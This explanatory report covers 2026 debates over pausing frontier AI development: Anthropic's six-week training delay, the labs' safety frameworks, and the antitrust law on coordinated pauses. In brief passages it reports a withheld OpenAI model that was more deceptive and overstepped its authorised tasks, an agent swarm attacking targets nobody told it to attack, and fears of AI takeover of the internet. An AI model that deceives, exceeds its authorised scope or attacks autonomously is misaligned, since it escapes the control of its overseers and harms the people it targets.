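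Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. Others suspected a commercial motive. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a personal blog post, points out that a pause would suit a company with billions of dollars coming in, because its revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. The same is true of any leading lab, so the suspicion can't settle whether a pause is a good idea, though it helps explain why rivals would want proof.

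### Anthropic reaches its threshold

The conditions in Appendix A soon became relevant. On 2 November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for AI speeding up AI research. In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration only afterwards, and warned that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a newsletter briefing. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that eight days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

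On 9 November, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

The determination does not clearly oblige Anthropic to delay anything. It could apply to future models, because Appendix A covers models that Anthropic is about to develop. But Anthropic would have to delay them only if it had clear evidence that no rival was close, or strong evidence that every close rival had its risks under control. The first seems unlikely, because Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic has neither, the last row of the table applies.

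### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that pretraining will start in January instead of November, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

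Reports differ on whether Anthropic is also holding back finished models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists pausing model launches among the company's voluntary steps.

Anthropic is also moving staff to safety and security work. Dozens of technical employees had already switched, and more than 100 others are following, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

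Anthropic had said in February that it could not promise unilateral action like this. The delay was small, though, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that six weeks is substantial in such a close race. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The group estimates, using its model, that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

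The estimate is so small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. When the run begins, it can use six more weeks of improvements, much like the jump in progress that Alaga and Schuett worried about at the end of a pause. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. These figures depend on one group's assumptions about how AI research speeds up, but they suggest that a lab can delay a training run without slowing down very much.

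Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that even a short delay seriously hurts a lab.

### What other labs have promised

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments make no exception for companies whose rivals are less careful. But they are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

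The companies' own frameworks are looser. The table compares the versions that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025 with Anthropic's current policy.

| Framework | What triggers a halt | Training or release | Whether rivals' conduct loosens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability without adequate safeguards | Release at High; development too at Critical | Yes, but OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
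| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level and reviewers don't accept the case that it is safe | Release, plus large-scale internal use for some AI research capabilities | Yes; Google may make its safeguards depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk | Development at the critical level; only release at the level below | Indirectly, since a model isn't unique if a rival's can do the same |
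| Anthropic, July 2026 | A highly capable model, under the conditions in Appendix A | Both | Yes |

xAI's framework of August 2025 is mostly about systems already in use. It provides for a temporary shutdown if leaving a system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely, which is a deployment correction of the kind that O'Brien and colleagues described.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's. Anthropic can drop any promise to delay if a rival is careless, whereas OpenAI may only partly lower its safeguards, and must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. All these exceptions share the weakness that if each lab waits for the others to adopt strong safeguards, none of them will.

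### What OpenAI held back and what it released

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters (2026) relayed an account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Withholding it was a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but the decision applied to one release, and OpenAI brought out a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

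OpenAI gave both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, its highest cyber-risk rating, "Critical", and released both. The UK AI Security Institute found that each model broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and used no active defenders. It said the result supports the rating.

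Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical. It had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level, and then apply them both during development and after release. OpenAI released two models rated Critical for hacking ability and held back another that had failed on behaviour. The safety of the two releases depends on how well the safeguards hold up against people trying to get round them.

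### The White House accord and a duty to pause

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. None of these measures requires a lab to pause. If an auditor found that a lab's safeguards had fallen behind its models, the lab would still decide how to respond.

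Amodei now wants a law that would let the government block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. The law would also bind his American rivals, which would address much of Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects its decisions to be contested, because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably. A regulator would face the same ambiguous tests that led Anthropic to give up its own thresholds. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. A cap would be easier to check than an argument that a model is safe, but it would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research.

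## Antitrust law and the September 2026 call to slow down

Until Congress passes a law like the one Amodei wants, labs that want to pause together have to agree on it among themselves, and US antitrust law may forbid that. A coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors to stop making something for a while, which is the same kind of agreement cartels make to raise prices.

### What the law forbids

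Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it in two ways. Under the per se rule, a court finds certain types of agreement illegal regardless of why the companies made them. Price fixing is the standard example, and courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way, because producing less pushes prices up. Under the rule of reason, which covers most agreements between competitors, the court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

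Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a coordinated pause could fall under the per se rule. His paper *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) cites NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits without further inquiry. But there the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because teams can't run a league without agreeing on some things. It still struck the limits down. Labs could argue that a verified pause also needs an agreement, but the comparison is weak because rivals can build AI models without agreeing on anything.

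A coordinated pause might also be unlawful under the rule of reason. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", without deciding whether the argument was true. It held that the rule of reason concerns only an agreement's effect on competition, and that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

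The usual argument for a pause is the same: competition makes labs cut corners, and the public will suffer. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never dealt with the labs. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so AI differs mainly in the scale of the harm.

Labs would do better to argue that cooperation improves the market. Customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, so a shared standard would let them buy with more confidence. This argument supports common safety tests more than a halt to training.

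European law leaves more room for a coordinated pause. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including limits on production or technical development. But it exempts an agreement that meets four conditions: it improves production or promotes progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and substantial competition remains. In 1999, the European Commission used this exception to approve a deal among washing machine makers to stop making or importing their least efficient machines, partly because of the environmental benefit to society. But the makers kept competing on their other machines, while a pause by every leading lab might leave little competition in frontier AI.

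### How the four versions fare

The legal risk of a pause depends on which of Alaga and Schuett's four versions the labs choose. Suppose again that lab A's model fails a test while labs B and C are training similar models.

Voluntary pausing carries little antitrust risk. A Section 1 case requires an agreement, and labs B and C haven't made one if they read lab A's results and each decides alone to stop. But neither has much reason to stop without knowing what the other will do. Felstead points to the 2023 open letter that asked every lab to pause for six months, after which no lab paused even though the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures.

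A pausing agreement carries the most antitrust risk, because the three labs would be signing a contract to restrict their own output. A plaintiff would use the same features that would make the contract work to prove an illegal agreement.

| Feature | Why the pause needs it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | B won't stop if it expects C to continue | It is the agreement |
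| Notice | B can't respond to a failure it hasn't heard about | It shows rivals telling each other about their development work |
| Verification | Each lab wants proof that the others have stopped | It shows rivals monitoring each other's output, as cartels do |
| Penalties | Cheating must cost more than it earns | They show that the labs meant the deal to bind |

Alaga and Schuett hoped that a mutual auditor would ease the antitrust problem, since each lab would sign a separate contract with it. Felstead agrees that this arrangement is easier to defend, but notes that one lab's failed test would still reduce another lab's output.

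Courts can also treat separate contracts with a go-between as one agreement. In Toys "R" Us v. FTC (2000), toy makers had each agreed separately with the retailer to restrict sales to warehouse clubs. An appeals court upheld the finding that the makers had conspired with one another, partly because each had agreed on condition that its rivals did too. Alaga and Schuett similarly suggest that labs might accept an auditor if their main competitors take part. Their workaround is therefore legally safest when each lab would sign up regardless of the others, but labs have the least need to coordinate in that case.

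A legal requirement to pause removes most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a binding law isn't a conspiracy. A regulator's request offers much less protection. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to buy up surplus petrol. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The same caution applies to the NSA's request to pause cryptography research. Each lab can agree to such a request on its own, but labs that made a pact first couldn't count on the request to protect them.

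Even a lab that expected to win in court might avoid a pausing agreement. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) writes that its lawyers would face the prospect of years of litigation, with triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what federal officials decide. Felstead also reports that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what safety cooperation the law allows.

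An unconditional promise to pause carries the least legal risk, but it is the hardest kind for a company to keep. A promise to pause only if competitors do is easier to keep but legally riskier, because if one lab publicly offers to slow down when its rivals do, and they accept, a plaintiff can argue that the result is an agreement.

### What Amodei proposed

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September 2026 calling for slower development. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

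In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the July incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had told it to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

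Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 they were capable enough to study, and Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The plan was to slow development in three steps without halting training.

Under the first step, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

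A lab that invites evaluators to check whether it keeps its own promises is not making an agreement with its rivals. But if those evaluators told another lab to stop because of something they had seen at the first, they would become a mutual auditor, which carries legal risks.

The second step was for labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support, and suggested that the government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

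The third step was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China. Amodei thought the most achievable goal was a ban on narrow uses such as building biological weapons. He thought shared testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. After the Chinese leader's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in the November sequel.

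The second step can't gain much time without the third. Amodei acknowledged that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than the American lead, and Raschka's comparison suggests that this lead is much shorter than a year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably a deal with China. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious about a deal.

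In November, Amodei proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is about a third of the shorter period Amodei had hoped for.

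### The response in Washington

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation within days, describing efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) called his comment the first public sign of the administration's view. The administration later dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one in his essay.

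David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call to slow down was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. The law allows any lab to slow down on its own, and Altman had already said that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to start work on safety. Anthropic partly met the challenge in November by delaying training for six weeks. But because the law leaves labs to act alone, each can slow down only in ways it can sustain if no other lab joins in.

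Opposition to an exemption crossed party lines. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big tech "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to act. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

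Some senators had already tried to create an antitrust exemption, securing a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The Washington Sun (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* that Congress was still weighing other AI measures for the bill on 3 December.

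### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, a kind of joint lobbying that the Supreme Court has long protected.

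The case depends on whether four public statements in nine hours amount to an agreement. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must include facts that point to an agreement, beyond the companies acting alike, since each may have made the same choice independently. Courts look for private contacts between the companies, a shared motive, and behaviour that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same.

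The plaintiffs' best precedent may be Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939). A cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight as recipients and demanded limits on cheap showings of their films. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy even without direct evidence that they had talked to one another. The Court held that it was enough for each distributor to go along with the plan knowing that the others had also been invited.

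Amodei's essay publicly invited other labs to slow down, and three rivals endorsed it the same day. A lab that slows down also loses customers unless its rivals do the same, and courts treat that kind of behaviour as suspicious.

But the cinema letter made specific demands, and the distributors acted on them. The statements of 12 September set no common limit on training or releases, and Amodei had said that coordination would need the government's help. A shared view that the industry should slow down is not an agreement to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, and Anthropic announced its training delay as its own decision. The subscribers would also have to show that they received less for their money, which is difficult while the labs keep releasing better models. The claim looks weak on the public evidence, but private messages between the companies could make it much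 stronger.

The law is stricter in two other respects. The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it reached a settlement with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, over an executive's remarks on a call with investors. In Europe, Article 101 covers "concerted practices", which require no agreement. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a series of public announcements in which competitors respond to one another can be evidence of a concerted practice.

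### Guidance, an exemption or a duty to pause

In mid-November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, a survey of antitrust experts on whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber chose the experts and doesn't say how many replied, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of opinion in the profession.

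Some experts thought existing law was enough, because courts can already use the rule of reason to distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion. That is plausible for common tests and sharing incident reports, but less convincing for a pause. One expert argued that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

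Guidance would be quicker than legislation and easier to correct. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plan. The two agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors lapsed in 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry on the subject, and several respondents asked them to protect safety cooperation. But guidance doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so even a favourable letter wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

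Congress could prevent such lawsuits with an exemption. Felstead (2025) suggests building on existing laws for information sharing and joint research. One of these, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and spares companies triple damages if they notify the government. Extending it to pauses would prevent courts from treating them as automatically illegal. *Professional Engineers*, which rejected safety as a justification for restricting competition, would still apply, so Congress would also need to direct courts to consider safety.

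Critics fear that any exemption would shelter a cartel. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. The leading labs could profit from a pause, since they would spend less on training and earn more from each existing model. Congress could reduce the danger by protecting a pause only if an outside test triggers it, a government official attends the talks, and the labs don't discuss prices. It could also set an end date. Even with these conditions, the labs would still know more than anyone else about whether a pause was necessary.

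A statutory duty to pause would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because each lab would answer to the government and would not need a promise from its rivals. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. It may become more likely in January, when control of Congress changes. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions on AI development, and Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

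Ferguson's suspicion would apply to a statute too, since established labs could lobby for rules that newcomers can't afford to meet. Congress would also have to define the danger threshold and the "similar" models that Alaga and Schuett left undefined. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait is much easier to write into law because it applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone can prove the model is dangerous.
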